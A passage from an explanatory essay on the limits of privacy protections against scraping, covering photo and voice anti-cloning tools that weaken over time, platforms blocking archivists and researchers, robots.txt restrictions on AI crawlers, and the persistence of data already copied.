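The protection weakens over time, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explained in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2022). The owner alters a photo once, to defeat that year's models, but a company that has copied the photo can try again with each new model. The researchers found that newer models could recognise people in photos altered to fool older ones. The owner can't change the company's copy, whereas Meta could repair its recording light after the sale.

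Old pictures are another weakness. One unaltered photo from a friend's wedding album may be enough for PimEyes to find a match, even if the person has carefully altered the rest.

Recordings have the same problem. AntiFake, which researchers at Washington University in St. Louis presented in 2023, adds faint noise to speech so that a clone made from it sounds like someone else. It protected more than 95% of recordings against five cloning systems. Two years later, other researchers found that processing the recordings before cloning them removed much of the protection. Such tools may still be worth using against a short-lived risk or a scraper who doesn't check the results. But someone who posts a video at fifteen would need the protection to work against the cloning systems available when she is thirty.

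### What a closed web costs

False refusals by data sources especially harm people who copy pages for the public's benefit. In August 2025 Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, from saving most of its pages, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive's copies. Reddit didn't accuse the archive of misusing anything, but the block took a record away from historians and from people trying to prove what somebody wrote before deleting it.

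Researchers have lost access even when a company knew what they were doing. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of a group at New York University that studied political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that sent the researchers the adverts they saw. Facebook said it was protecting privacy, while the researchers said it was stopping scrutiny of its advertising. Facebook knew more about the project than almost any website knows about its scrapers, but it also had an interest in whether the research continued.

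A legal right of access can separate researchers from other scrapers, because an official can check a university's credentials more easily than a website can. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. The arrangement would be more useful to a university team with time to apply than to a local reporter comparing a landlord's adverts.

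Restrictions also change which text remains open to scrapers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within a year, more than a quarter of the most important and actively maintained sources in a large collection of web text used to train AI had restricted their text through robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites banned at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of sites that spread misinformation. An AI company that obeys robots.txt may therefore end up with worse material than one that ignores it.

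### Copies already taken

None of these measures affects copies made before a site adopted it. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has been collecting web pages since 2008 and gives its collection away. A site that starts blocking scrapers now mostly hinders newcomers, including a university that wants to study face search, while PimEyes keeps the faces it has already indexed.

Courts can order a scraper to delete its copies, as happened to hiQ, but the order binds only the company in the case, not customers who have already bought the data. Data is easier to withdraw from a dataset made of links. LAION-5B, a well-known image dataset for training AI, contains web addresses instead of the pictures themselves. If a photo is taken off its original site, people who download the images later won't get it, but those who already downloaded it still have it.

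Old copies become less useful for some purposes. A woman's people-search profile from 2019 may give an address she has since left, and a stalker who relies on it will go to the wrong house. Her face changes much more slowly, so PimEyes may still match her to an old staff photo after her former employer has deleted the page it was on. PimEyes may then return a link to the deleted page, and the Internet Archive may have a copy with her name on it.
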